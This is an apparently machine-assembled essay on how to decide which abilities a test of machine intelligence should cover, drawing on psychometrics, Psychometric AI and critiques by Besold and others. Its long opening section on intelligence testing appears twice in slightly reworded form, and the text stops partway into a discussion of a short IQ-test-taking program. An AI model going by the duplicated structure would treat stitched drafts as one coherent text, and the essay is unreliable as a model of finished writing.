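# Choosing What to Test for in Machine Intelligence

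## Intelligence tests for people and the idea of giving them to machines

The scope problem in testing artificial intelligence is how to decide, and justify, which abilities and tasks a test should cover. A computer system might play chess well, translate contracts badly, and fail completely at judging whether a customer is angry, so how intelligent it looks depends on which of those tasks the tester includes.

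Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people for more than a century. Their tests are the natural place to start, partly because they come with extensive statistics on what the scores mean, and partly because AI researchers have borrowed them since the 1960s.

### How psychologists build an intelligence test

An intelligence test consists of items, which are single questions or puzzles with a rule for scoring the answer. An item might require a person to continue a series of numbers, define a word, or choose the shape that completes a pattern. Most intelligence tests are test batteries, sets of tests that a person takes together, each with its own kind of item. The psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), described the US Army's tests from the First World War as this kind of set. One part seemed to draw on arithmetic, another on verbal relations,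 and another on logic. Psychologists expected these special abilities to cancel out in the total score, which would then reflect whatever the parts had in common.

A score of 34 out of 50 could be excellent or poor, depending on how other people do on the same test. Test makers therefore give the test to a large sample of people and report later scores relative to that sample. The reference figures from the sample are called the test's norms. Modern IQ scales usually set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores, at 15. Someone who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 98% of the sample. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, warned readers not to mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. People know how to isolate length, he argued, whether they are measuring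 soldiers or a heap of bricks, but an intelligence test is a different sort of measure.

Norms are also only as good as the sample used to set them. Before the war, psychologists put the "mental age" of the average American adult (the age at which a typical child gets the same score) at about sixteen. Army testing lowered the figure to about fourteen, which alarmed much of the public. Boring attributed the alarm to ignorance. The figure had fallen because the data were better, not because people had become less intelligent.

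A test is reliable if people come out in about the same order when they take it again, or take an equivalent version. In the 1904 paper *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman used correlations to check this for the examinations at a boys' school. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) Examination papers in the same subject correlated at 0.86 on average, and whole examinations at 0.95. Spearman added that these high correlations concern only the reliability of the testing, and do not settle whether different examinations test different kinds of intelligence, of unequal value.

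That open question is about validity. Intelligence, verbal ability and reasoning ability are constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct the test is named after. A mathematics test full of long word problems has a validity problem because it partly measures reading. A test can also leave out important parts of the construct, a fault called construct underrepresentation. Patrick Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* gives the example of a vocabulary test, which is a useful indicator of verbal ability but doesn't cover other parts of it, such as understanding a paragraph.

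This is a small example of the scope problem, but people who call a vocabulary test too narrow can judge it against a fairly settled idea of verbal ability. The idea of intelligence as a whole is much less settled.

### One general ability or several

Most of the evidence about how mental abilities are related comes from correlations between tests. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, including ones that look unrelated. Among the 22 boys at Spearman's school who were taking music lessons, the average correlation between standings in classics, French, English and mathematics was 0.71. More surprisingly, the ability to tell two notes apart by pitch also correlated with school standing, at 0.57.

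Factor analysis accounts for a table of such correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose three tests share one factor, which correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with number series and 0.6 with mental rotation. These figures are the tests' loadings. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings, which gives 0.56 for vocabulary and number series, 0.48 for vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 for number series and rotation. In practice, the analyst starts with the observed correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in people's scores that is associated with the factor, which is 64%, 49% and 36% for these three tests.

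Spearman concluded that one general factor was enough, and that each score reflected this factor plus something specific to the test. Psychologists now call the general factor g, or the g factor. It is a statistical factor that accounts for much of the positive correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. In the models that Kyllonen reviews, it accounts for 30–70% of the differences between people on any given test.

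Spearman went further and argued that the element common to the school subjects was *identical* to the element common to pitch discrimination and musical talent. His evidence was weak for such a strong claim, since it came from only 22 boys. The raw correlation between the two groups of measures was 0.56. Spearman treated the imperfect agreement within each group as measurement noise and corrected for it by dividing 0.56 by √(0.40 × 0.71), where 0.40 and 0.71 are the average correlations within the groups. The result was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and averaging it with the result of a second method gave 1.00.

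In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone pointed out a different weakness. If we add a reading test to the example above, also with a loading of 0.8, reading and vocabulary should correlate by 0.64 on a one-factor account. If they actually correlate by 0.80, they share something that the other tests lack. Thurstone noted that such group factors, shared by some tests in a table but not all, are common, and that Spearman's method could deal with them only indirectly. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), a presidential address to the American Psychological Association, he addressed the problem of isolating the different mental abilities with new analytical methods. He later gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and found evidence for seven "primary mental abilities": reasoning, understanding words, producing words quickly, doing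 arithmetic, picturing shapes in space, remembering pairs of items and spotting visual details fast.

The two pictures turned out to be compatible, because the narrower abilities correlate with one another. An analyst can therefore run a factor analysis on the factors themselves, and a general factor appears above them. Most later models are hierarchies of this kind. John Carroll published the most influential one in 1993, after reanalysing 460 datasets from almost a century of research. He had to judge for himself which factors from different studies were the same, and Kyllonen calls those judgements informed but subjective.

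Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory merges Carroll's hierarchy with an older model by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from crystallised intelligence (knowledge acquired from one's culture). CHC has three levels: general intelligence, or g, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers in this tradition count about 80 narrow abilities. The table gives a narrow ability and a test for each of the seven broad abilities in the Woodcock-Johnson battery, the commercial test most closely tied to the theory.

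| Broad ability | A narrow ability within it | A test of the narrow ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction | Identify the rule behind a set of geometric figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallised intelligence) | Lexical knowledge | Name familiar and unfamiliar objects in pictures |
| Visual processing | Mental rotation | Find the designs that match another after rotation |
| Short-term memory | Working memory | Repeat a series of random numbers backwards |
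| Long-term storage and retrieval | Ideational fluency | Say as many words from a category as possible in one minute |
| Auditory processing | Phonetic coding | Hear separate syllables or sounds and say the whole word |
| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Circle the two identical numbers in each row of six, against the clock |

### Where the breadth comes from

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), one of the best-known intelligence tests for adults, covers such varied abilities that it is hard to think of one trick that would work on every part. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), Selmer Bringsjord's introduction to a journal issue on the subject, singles out the Comprehension subtest, in which the examiner asks questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. A good answer requires some knowledge of materials, some common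 sense about cars and the ability to put both into words. The editions that AI researchers worked with also had a subtest in which people arranged jumbled pictures to make a story, which requires understanding what causes what and what the characters are trying to do. Another part of the WAIS tests simple recall of digits.

But people chose that breadth. Factor analysis starts from a table of test scores, so an ability that none of the tests draws on cannot show up among the factors. Spearman worked mainly with school subjects and tests of the senses. During the Second World War, psychologists in the Army Air Force wrote tests of mechanics, judgement, foresight and planning, as well as tests on film. J. P. Guilford then added measures of creativity. In each case, somebody had to think of the ability and write a test for it before factor analysis could find it.

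The clearest example is emotional intelligence, which is missing from Carroll's survey because the old datasets contained no tests of it. Psychologists only introduced the concept around the time the survey appeared. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave people tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions alongside a conventional battery, and found an emotional intelligence factor at the same level as the other broad abilities. Carroll also left out smell and touch, because his definition of cognitive abilities did not cover them. CHC includes them, and Kyllonen's comparison of the models lists sixteen broad abilities for CHC and eight for Carroll.

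Wendy Johnson, who helped build a rival model of human abilities, said that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it", a criticism she applied to her own work as much as to Carroll's. The method can't supply a test that nobody wrote. I think it is still useful, because it can show a researcher that two tests with different names measure nearly the same thing, which is a good reason to drop one of them.

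## Intelligence tests for people and the idea of giving them to machines

The scope problem in testing machine intelligence is how to decide, and justify, which abilities and tasks a test should cover. A computer system might play chess well, translate contracts badly, and fail completely at judging whether a customer is angry. How intelligent it looks depends on which of those tasks the tester includes.

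Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people for more than a century. Their tests are the natural place to start, partly because they come with extensive statistics on what the scores mean, and partly because AI researchers have borrowed them since the 1960s.

### How psychologists build an intelligence test

An intelligence test consists of items, which are single questions or puzzles with a rule for scoring the answer, such as continuing a series of numbers, defining a word or choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Most intelligence tests are test batteries, which are sets of tests taken together, each with its own kind of item. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring described the US Army's wartime tests as a battery in which one part seemed to draw on arithmetic, another on verbal relations and another on logic. Psychologists expected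 these special abilities to cancel out in the total score, which would then reflect whatever the parts had in common.

A raw score such as 34 out of 50 means little alone, because it could be brilliant or dismal. The makers of a test therefore give it to a large sample of people and report every later score relative to the people in that sample. The reference figures are called the test's norms. Modern IQ scales usually set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, at 15. Someone who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 98% of the sample. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned readers not to mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler. People know how to isolate length, whether they are measuring soldiers or bricks, but an intelligence test is a different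 sort of measure.

Norms are also only as accurate as the sample they come from. Before the First World War, psychologists put the "mental age" of the average American adult (the age at which a typical child gets the same score) at about sixteen. Army testing lowered the estimate to about fourteen, which alarmed much of the public. Boring attributed the alarm to ignorance. The estimate had fallen because the data were better, not because people had become less intelligent.

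A test is reliable if it ranks people in about the same order when they retake it or take an equivalent version. In the 1904 paper *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman used correlations to check the reliability of examinations at a boys' school. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they match perfectly.) Examination papers in the same subject correlated with each other at 0.86 on average, and whole examinations at 0.95. Spearman added that these high figures concern only the reliability of the testing, not whether the examinations test different kinds of intelligence, of unequal value.

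That open question is about validity. Intelligence is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct the test is named after. A mathematics test full of long word problems is less valid because it partly measures reading. A test can also fail to cover important parts of what it is meant to measure, which is called construct underrepresentation. Patrick Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, gives the example of a vocabulary test, which is a useful indicator of verbal ability but leaves out other parts of it, such as understanding a paragraph.

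This is a smaller version of the scope problem. People who call a vocabulary test too narrow can judge it against a fairly settled idea of verbal ability, whereas the idea of intelligence as a whole is much less settled.

### One general ability or several

Most of the evidence about how mental abilities fit together comes from correlations between tests. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, including ones that look unrelated. Among the 22 boys at Spearman's school who were taking music lessons, the average correlation between standings in different school subjects was 0.71. Even the ability to tell two notes apart by pitch correlated with school standing, at 0.57.

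Factor analysis accounts for a table of such correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose three tests share one factor, which correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with number series and 0.6 with mental rotation. These correlations are the tests' loadings. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings: 0.56 for vocabulary and number series, 0.48 for vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 for number series and rotation. The analyst starts with the observed correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance in that test's scores associated with the factor, which here is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for number series and 36% for rotation.

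Spearman concluded that one general factor was enough, and that each score reflected this factor plus something specific to the test. Psychologists now call this statistical factor the g factor. It accounts for much of the positive correlation between people's scores on different mental tests and, in the main models that Kyllonen reviews, for 30–70% of the differences between people on any given test.

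Spearman went further and argued that the element common to the school subjects was *identical* to the element common to pitch discrimination and musical talent. His evidence for this was weak, since it came from only 22 boys. The raw correlation between the two groups of measures was 0.56. Spearman treated the imperfect agreement within each group as measurement noise and corrected for it by dividing 0.56 by √(0.40 × 0.71), where 0.40 and 0.71 are the correlations within the groups. The result was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and averaging it with the result of a second method gave 1.00.

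In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone saw a different weakness in Spearman's method, which could deal only indirectly with group factors. These are factors common to some tests in a table but not to all, and Thurstone pointed out that they turn up frequently. Suppose a reading test, also with a loading of 0.8, is added to the example above. On a one-factor account, reading and vocabulary should correlate by 0.64. If they correlate by 0.80 instead, they share something that the other tests lack. *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), Thurstone's presidential address to the American Psychological Association, took up the problem of isolating the different mental abilities with new analytical methods. He also gave a broader set of tests to a larger group, all college students, and found evidence for seven "primary mental abilities": reasoning, understanding words,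 producing words quickly, doing arithmetic, picturing shapes in space, remembering pairs of items and spotting visual details fast.

The two views turned out to be compatible. Narrower abilities correlate with one another, so an analyst can run a factor analysis on the factors themselves and find a general factor above them. John Carroll published an influential hierarchy of this kind in 1993, after reanalysing 460 datasets from almost a century of research. Besides the statistical analysis, Carroll had to judge which factors from different studies overlapped in content, and Kyllonen calls those judgements informed but subjective.

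Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, merges Carroll's hierarchy with an older model by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from crystallised intelligence (knowledge acquired from one's culture). CHC has general intelligence, g, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers in this tradition count about 80 narrow abilities. The table gives a narrow ability and a test for each of the seven broad abilities in the Woodcock-Johnson battery, a commercial test with close ties to the theory.

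| Broad ability | A narrow ability within it | A test of the narrow ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction | Identify the rule behind a set of geometric figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallised intelligence) | Lexical knowledge | Name familiar and unfamiliar objects in pictures |
| Visual processing | Mental rotation | Find the designs that match another after rotation |
| Short-term memory | Working memory | Repeat a series of random numbers backwards |
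| Long-term storage and retrieval | Ideational fluency | Say as many words from a category as possible in one minute |
| Auditory processing | Phonetic coding | Hear separate syllables or sounds and say the whole word |
| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Circle the two identical numbers in a row of six, against the clock |

### Where the breadth comes from

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS, one of the best-known batteries for adults, tests such varied abilities that it is hard to think of one trick that would get somebody through all of it. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), Selmer Bringsjord's introduction to a journal issue on the subject, singles out the Comprehension subtest, in which the examiner asks questions in ordinary conversation, such as why manufacturers make car tyres out of rubber and not plastic. A good answer takes some knowledge of materials,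 some common sense about cars and the ability to put both into words. The editions that AI researchers worked with also had a subtest in which people put jumbled pictures into an order that makes a story, which requires understanding cause and effect and what the characters are trying to do. Another subtest measures plain recall of digits.

People chose the range of abilities that intelligence tests cover. Factor analysis starts from a table of test scores, so it cannot find an ability that none of the tests draws on. Spearman worked mainly with school subjects and tests of the senses. During the Second World War, psychologists in the Army Air Force wrote tests of mechanics, judgement, foresight and planning, as well as a set of tests presented on film. J. P. Guilford later added measures of creativity. Each time, somebody had to think of the ability and write a test for it before factor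 analysis could find it.

Emotional intelligence is the clearest example. Carroll's survey has no such factor because the concept dates only from about 1993 and the old datasets contained no tests of it. Kyllonen reports that in 2014 MacCann and colleagues gave people tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions alongside a conventional battery, and found an emotional intelligence factor at the level of the broad abilities. Carroll excluded smell and touch by definition, since he did not count them as cognitive abilities. CHC includes them, which is one reason Kyllonen's comparison of the models lists sixteen broad abilities for CHC and eight for Carroll.

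Wendy Johnson, who helped build a rival model, said of her own work as much as Carroll's that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". The method cannot identify tests that nobody has written, but it is still useful for finding tests with different names that measure nearly the same thing, which is a good reason to drop one of them.

Boring's article contains the famous line "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant it as a starting point, to hold only until research allowed something better. This definition doesn't help someone choose tests, because it applies only after the tests have been chosen. If a singing test replaced story arrangement, "what the tests test" would change, and the definition would fit the new battery as well as it fit the old one.

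Boring did propose going further, by correlating other measures of performance with the existing tests. A new measure that correlates well depends partly on intelligence, while one that doesn't reflects a special ability instead. New measures are therefore judged against the existing tests, but the procedure offers no way to judge those tests themselves. In a paper on the history of the field, Gökhan Akbay describes defining, measuring and explaining intelligence as a closed circuit, with no benchmark that was truly independent of the tests. Boring himself ran into the procedure's limits with animals. A rat in a maze shows some ability, but he would not call the maze a test of intelligence until somebody had established the correlation.

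Lippmann had illustrated this choice a few months earlier in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922). He imagined a committee of two football coaches, a boxing promoter and a golf writer, told to devise a one-hour test of the athletic capacity of all men everywhere, for their whole careers. The committee could no doubt produce a reliable test, but it might be unfair to athletes whose sports the committee didn't represent, such as swimmers.

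### The idea reaches AI

*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) described ANALOGY, a program for a single type of test item, "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Thomas Evans chose these questions partly because testers used them as a touchstone of intelligence. The program's input was a description of each figure, written by hand as a list of lines and arcs, rather than the drawing itself. The first half of the program split each figure into separate objects, computed relations such as "inside" and "above", and checked which objects were rotated, resized or reflected copies of others. The second half generated rules that turn A into B, then loosened each rule just enough that it also turned C into one of the answer figures. Its answer was the figure whose rule needed the least loosening.

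In Evans's worked example, A is a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above. In B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. C has a Z inside another closed shape, again with a dot above. ANALOGY selected the figure with the Z to the left of that shape and no dot, as did everyone Evans had asked. On a test of 30 such questions, the median score of college-preparatory students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. Evans estimated that ANALOGY, which had not yet taken a complete test, would get between 15 and 20. That would put a program from 1964 roughly level with high-school students on this kind of question, the only kind in the battery it could answer.

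In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, complained to a room of psychologists that their many small experiments never added up to a theory of the mind. One remedy he suggested was to write a single program that performs many different experimental tasks and takes in the instructions for each. Alternatively, the program could take a standard intelligence test, the WAIS or the older Stanford-Binet, which Newell credited Bert Green with having called for in 1964. The variety appealed to Newell because it would force one system to do all the tasks. He was less worried about whether the variety was complete. Elsewhere in the paper, he proposed chess as a task for psychologists to study in full. He answered the objection that chess leaves out a lot of mental life by saying that no task is universal: "Concern with completeness can be saved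 for later iterations."

Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski later turned Newell's suggestion into a research programme, Psychometric AI, which aims to build machines that do well on established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. After IBM's question-answering system Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered on behalf of researchers on human intelligence to construct a unique battery of tests and give the computer an actual IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the easier level, programmers could supply data along with algorithms for organising it after the fact. At the harder level, they had to supply all the algorithms before any data, and the information would have to organise itself, as Detterman believed it does in people.

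Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, quote more of the challenge, including who would write the battery: Detterman, the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research. They also raise the separate objection that machines have no normative population to score against. Detterman's plan left the choice of tests to the specialists. That is reasonable enough while the aim is an IQ score, because the specialists have a hundred years of practice at choosing tests for people. It gives much less guidance on which tests to add for anyone who thinks that a machine's intelligence might include abilities outside those batteries.

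## What "all tests of mental ability" would include

Psychometric AI appears to settle which tests to add by including all of them. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) first defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it "excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence". They soon replaced this with a definition that covers a wider range of tests. It describes Psychometric AI as the field that builds machines whose performance is at least solid on "all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability", including tests of artistic and literary creativity and of mechanical ability.

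The revision lowered the required standard from excelling to solid performance, but greatly extended the range of tests. It also defines a field of research, whereas the original defined when an agent counts as intelligent. Critics have still read the revision as a criterion for intelligence, which is fair, since Bringsjord and Schimanski offered it as a less naive version of the same idea.

### Why the definition grew

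In a 1987 book, Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein objected to giving IQ tests to machines because somebody would have to prepare the machine specially for each task, and nobody could explain a new task to it in ordinary conversation. Bringsjord and Schimanski thought this was a good objection to narrow tests, such as the geometric analogies that Evans's program solved, but not to the WAIS, because its Comprehension questions are themselves a conversation.

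They expected a further objection, that even the WAIS is narrow compared with everything human minds can do. They agreed, which is why they added "mental ability". Following the psychologist Robert Sternberg, they would call someone with great musical aptitude brilliant even if that person scored low on academic tests. They also pointed to the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people list as many unusual uses for tin cans as possible, and professional judges score the answers by fixed criteria.

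A tester who agrees that the best intelligence tests leave out mental abilities that matter needs some way of recognising those abilities. The only guidance in the definition is the words "established", "validated" and "mental ability".

### Established by whom, and when

In 2003 Bringsjord and Schimanski were working through the WAIS one subtest at a time with a robot called PERI. PERI had mastered Block Design, in which people copy a pattern with coloured blocks, and Picture Arrangement, the story-ordering task, was next. But Picture Arrangement is in neither the 2008 nor the 2024 edition of the test, according to *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5*, a comparison by its publisher, Pearson. AI researchers were still studying story arrangement in 2011, when the journal issue that *Psychometric artificial intelligence* introduced included a paper on it.

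Comprehension is still on the WAIS, but it is outside the core set in both editions, so a person can now get a full-scale IQ without taking it. That IQ is based on seven subtests, down from ten. Pearson advertises that the core set takes 45 minutes, compared with 70 for the older one. The shorter test helps a tired patient in a clinic, but saving time is no reason to drop a subtest when testing a computer.

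Taking the list of tests from a wider authority than one publisher would help only a little. The Buros Center for Testing has a catalogue of over 3,500 commercially available tests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it reviews only commercially available tests in English that document at least some technical data, such as estimates of reliability. A test that researchers share free of charge, or one that exists only in Japanese, wouldn't qualify for review. These criteria are reasonable for people who buy tests, but Buros didn't design them to determine what a machine must be able to do.

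### Validated for what

"Validated" is a less firm criterion than it seems. Bringsjord and Schimanski asked only that a test meet the ordinary statistical standards of psychometrics, and those standards don't certify tests. Under the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying which. Evidence that a mathematics test is good for placing students in courses doesn't show that it is good for evaluating their teachers.

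A test's developer has to supply evidence for the intended uses of its scores, and anyone who wants to use them differently has to supply evidence for that use. A laboratory that gives the WAIS to a robot therefore needs evidence of its own, because the publisher's evidence comes from people.

Validation also has to start with a statement of what the construct includes. Psychologists can criticise an anxiety test for measuring a racing heart but ignoring worried thoughts because they have already decided that both are part of anxiety. A tester of mental ability as a whole is still looking for such a statement, and validation can't supply it because validation depends on having one.

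### Hard cases for "mental ability"

Bringsjord and Schimanski include musical talent among mental abilities, but they rely on Sternberg's theory of intelligence to do so. Spearman might have agreed for a different reason, since he argued that musical talent and school subjects share a common element. Someone who thinks of music as a trained skill of the ear and hand could reject both arguments without being mistaken about the tests.

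There was no established test of emotional intelligence in 1980, although people could presumably read and manage emotions then too. A machine that passed every established test that year would therefore not have been tested for it.

Whether to include manual skill is harder to decide. People do Block Design with their hands, and PERI needed a jointed arm and a gripper. Yet the 2024 WAIS has a new Nonmotor Index for people with motor difficulties, which makes sense only if moving the blocks is incidental to what the examiner wants to measure. "Mechanical ability" could likewise mean being good with tools or understanding how mechanisms behave. One system in the 2011 journal issue did respectably on part of the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, which tests understanding. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*,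 point out that some people score poorly on some of the tests in the wider definition. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, and a definition of intelligence that he does not meet must be flawed.

Finally, the definition would leave out an ability that depends on a sense no human has, even though nobody had judged the ability unimportant. Sharks find buried prey by detecting weak electric fields, and an underwater robot with the same sense might work out what lay under the sand. CHC counts touch and smell among the broad abilities, so it is hard to see why this one should be any less mental. But psychologists could not validate a test of it in the ordinary way, because no human could take the test, and Besold and colleagues note that there is no normative population of machines to use instead.

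### Every possible test, or every test so far

"All tests" is ambiguous. Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, distinguished two readings. The stronger one requires a machine to pass every test that anyone might ever validate, for every conceivable mental capacity. Besold thought this was useless as a standard for evaluation, and indeed nobody could ever report that a machine had met it.

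Under the weaker reading, a machine must pass every validated test available at a given time. This is an enormous but finite number of tests, and Besold thought it was almost certainly what Bringsjord and Schimanski meant. But the standard then changes whenever the set of validated tests changes. The 2024 WAIS, for example, introduced Running Digits, a new test of working memory, so a machine could meet the standard one year and fail it the next without having changed.

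The 2003 paper doesn't fully support Besold. Bringsjord and Schimanski considered the objection that their programme would be ill-defined if it required success on any test that could possibly exist. They rejected the objection and said they wanted PERI to pass validated tests it had never seen. This is more demanding than passing a fixed list, and testers could check it to some extent by holding tests back until the builders had finished. (Bringsjord later worked on a bounded version, the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which testers construct the tests from a fixed set of ingredients.) Still, success on ten unseen tests is good evidence about other tests only if the ten are a fair sample of a population that somebody has defined.

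### Modules, and Descartes's distinction

Another weakness of a fixed list is that a machine could pass every test on it by using a separate program for each. Besold raised this objection to the original definition, and it applies equally to the wider one if its list is finite. Given 200 tests, engineers could write 200 programs and add a selector that recognises which test the machine is facing and runs the matching program. The system's intelligence would then consist of choosing the right program.

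PERI's method for Block Design gives an idea of what one of these modules might look like:

1. PERI records the colours, dimensions and markings of the blocks.
2. It takes in a picture of the target pattern.
3. It divides the picture into more and more pieces until each piece matches part of an available block.
4. It searches for an unused block to match each piece, and the arm puts the block in place.

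According to Bringsjord and Schimanski, PERI could work out any Block Design pattern in under a second of computing time, and the same algorithm covered a whole mathematical family of block puzzles. The algorithm is impressively general within block puzzles, but it doesn't help with defining a word. Bringsjord and Schimanski recommended a strategy of "divide and conquer", and were fairly confident that a machine able to pass the established tests could also do many other things. The module argument is a reason to doubt this.

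Passing some tests is a stronger reason to call a program intelligent than passing others. A few lines of code can repeat digits backwards. But a program that could answer any question the examiner asked in the Comprehension test would need to know a lot about everyday life, and it would be odd to dismiss its performance as a trick. Even a finite list of tests can allow an unlimited number of questions.

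Both papers connect the problem to René Descartes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1637 passage in which he accepted that machines might match or surpass people at some things but insisted that they would always fail at others. Reason "is a universal instrument which can serve for all contingencies", he wrote, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for every particular action. He concluded that no machine could contain enough arrangements to act in all the events of life as reason lets us. Bringsjord and Schimanski restate this as the claim that a machine could pass any test for a particular mental power, but no machine could pass a test for any mental power whatsoever.

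"For every test, there is a machine that passes it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a machine that passes every test", because it allows a different machine for each test. If the list of tests is finite, engineers can combine these machines into one that passes every test by putting them all in a box with a selector. They can't do this with an endless list, because they would never finish filling the box. Descartes's argument depended on life being too varied for a machine to handle with a stock of special arrangements, and a fixed list of tests removes that variety.

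His prediction about machines now looks wrong, since a single language model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems without having been built with a separate module for each. The distinction is still useful, because a tester can't learn whether a system has a general ability or many special ones from tests its builders prepared for alone.

### What a perfect score could miss

Besold's other objection would apply even to a machine with no modules. He argued that psychometric tests measure performance on tasks researchers associate with intelligence, rather than intelligence itself, and that some of those associations rest on little more than plausibility and general agreement in the field. If a machine beat people on every available test, we would know only that it was better at those tasks. Besold compared this to savant syndrome, in which someone has an exceptional skill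 alongside serious mental disabilities.

A strict behaviourist holds that if a person and a machine perform alike on every test, no further difference could make one of them intelligent and the other not. Bringsjord and Schimanski were sympathetic to this approach, and placed Psychometric AI among the views based on how a system performs rather than on invisible properties. Besold replied that even a behaviourist should hesitate, because the available tests might not yet cover every aspect of intelligence.

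This reply is convincing, and it doesn't depend on any hidden essence of intelligence. The missing aspect could be visible in behaviour but untested, as emotional intelligence once was. Bringsjord and Schimanski left room for the same possibility. They said they didn't know whether, if PERI ever excelled on all established tests, we should call it a genius or conclude that human intelligence goes well beyond what can be tested.

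Besold still saw value in the programme, because scores make it easy to compare systems and see progress. He also thought that any human-level AI would eventually have to do well on psychometric tests. A year later, in the paper with the Hawking example, he and his colleagues seriously doubted that as well.

The programme has since changed. *The Minimal Cognitive Grid+, Universal Cognition and Perceptual Performance* (Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald, 2024) makes test scores only one of three parts of a measure of cognitive power adapted from work by Antonio Lieto. The other two are a ratio of functional to structural components and generality, which depends on how many cognitive faculties the system has and how they are connected. Generality gives credit for breadth directly, but somebody must first decide which faculties to count, the same decision that "mental ability" left open in 2003.

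### The scope problem, stated exactly

Someone who designs a test of machine intelligence, for a given class of subjects at a given date, has to answer three questions:

1. **What belongs?** Which abilities should the test cover, and which tasks should represent each of them?
2. **What justifies including it?** What is the reason for including each ability, and does the same reason apply to anything the designer has left out?
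3. **When does the list close?** At what date, or by what rule, does the designer stop adding abilities, and what would be a good reason to reopen the list?

Besold and colleagues put versions of these questions to Detterman, who had offered to have specialists assemble a unique battery of tests for machines. They asked what the criteria for inclusion would be and what would happen if a machine passed. The specialists might be tempted to look for a new battery that people could pass and the machine couldn't, much as websites use distorted letters to keep out automated programs. They could then keep adding tests for as long as machines kept passing, whatever the tests measured.

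An answer to one question often restricts the answers to the others. For example, the reason for testing touch affects whether the list should include the robot's ability to sense electric fields. If touch is included because humans have it, the electric sense doesn't belong, and the list can end once it covers human abilities. But if touch is included because it lets an agent find out about its surroundings, the list should also include the electric sense and any other sense that an engineer might build later.

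## Why a test that works for people may not work for machines

A designer who decides to test only human abilities can take all the tests from psychology. But the evidence about what the scores mean comes from studies of people, and some of it may not apply to machines.

People with faster reaction times when choosing between several signals, for example, also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Besold and colleagues asked whether to expect the same correlation in machines. A pocket calculator responds faster than any person, but its speed isn't a sign of intelligence.

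IQ tests also omit some abilities that nearly everyone has, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo pointed out. This makes sense in a test for people, because a question that every adult answers correctly can't help to rank adults. An examiner can safely assume that a person who completes a difficult number series also understands simple requests, but can't assume the same of a machine.

### A short program with an above-average IQ

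In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program that could take IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project, a quarter of a semester's work. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it consisted of about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words.

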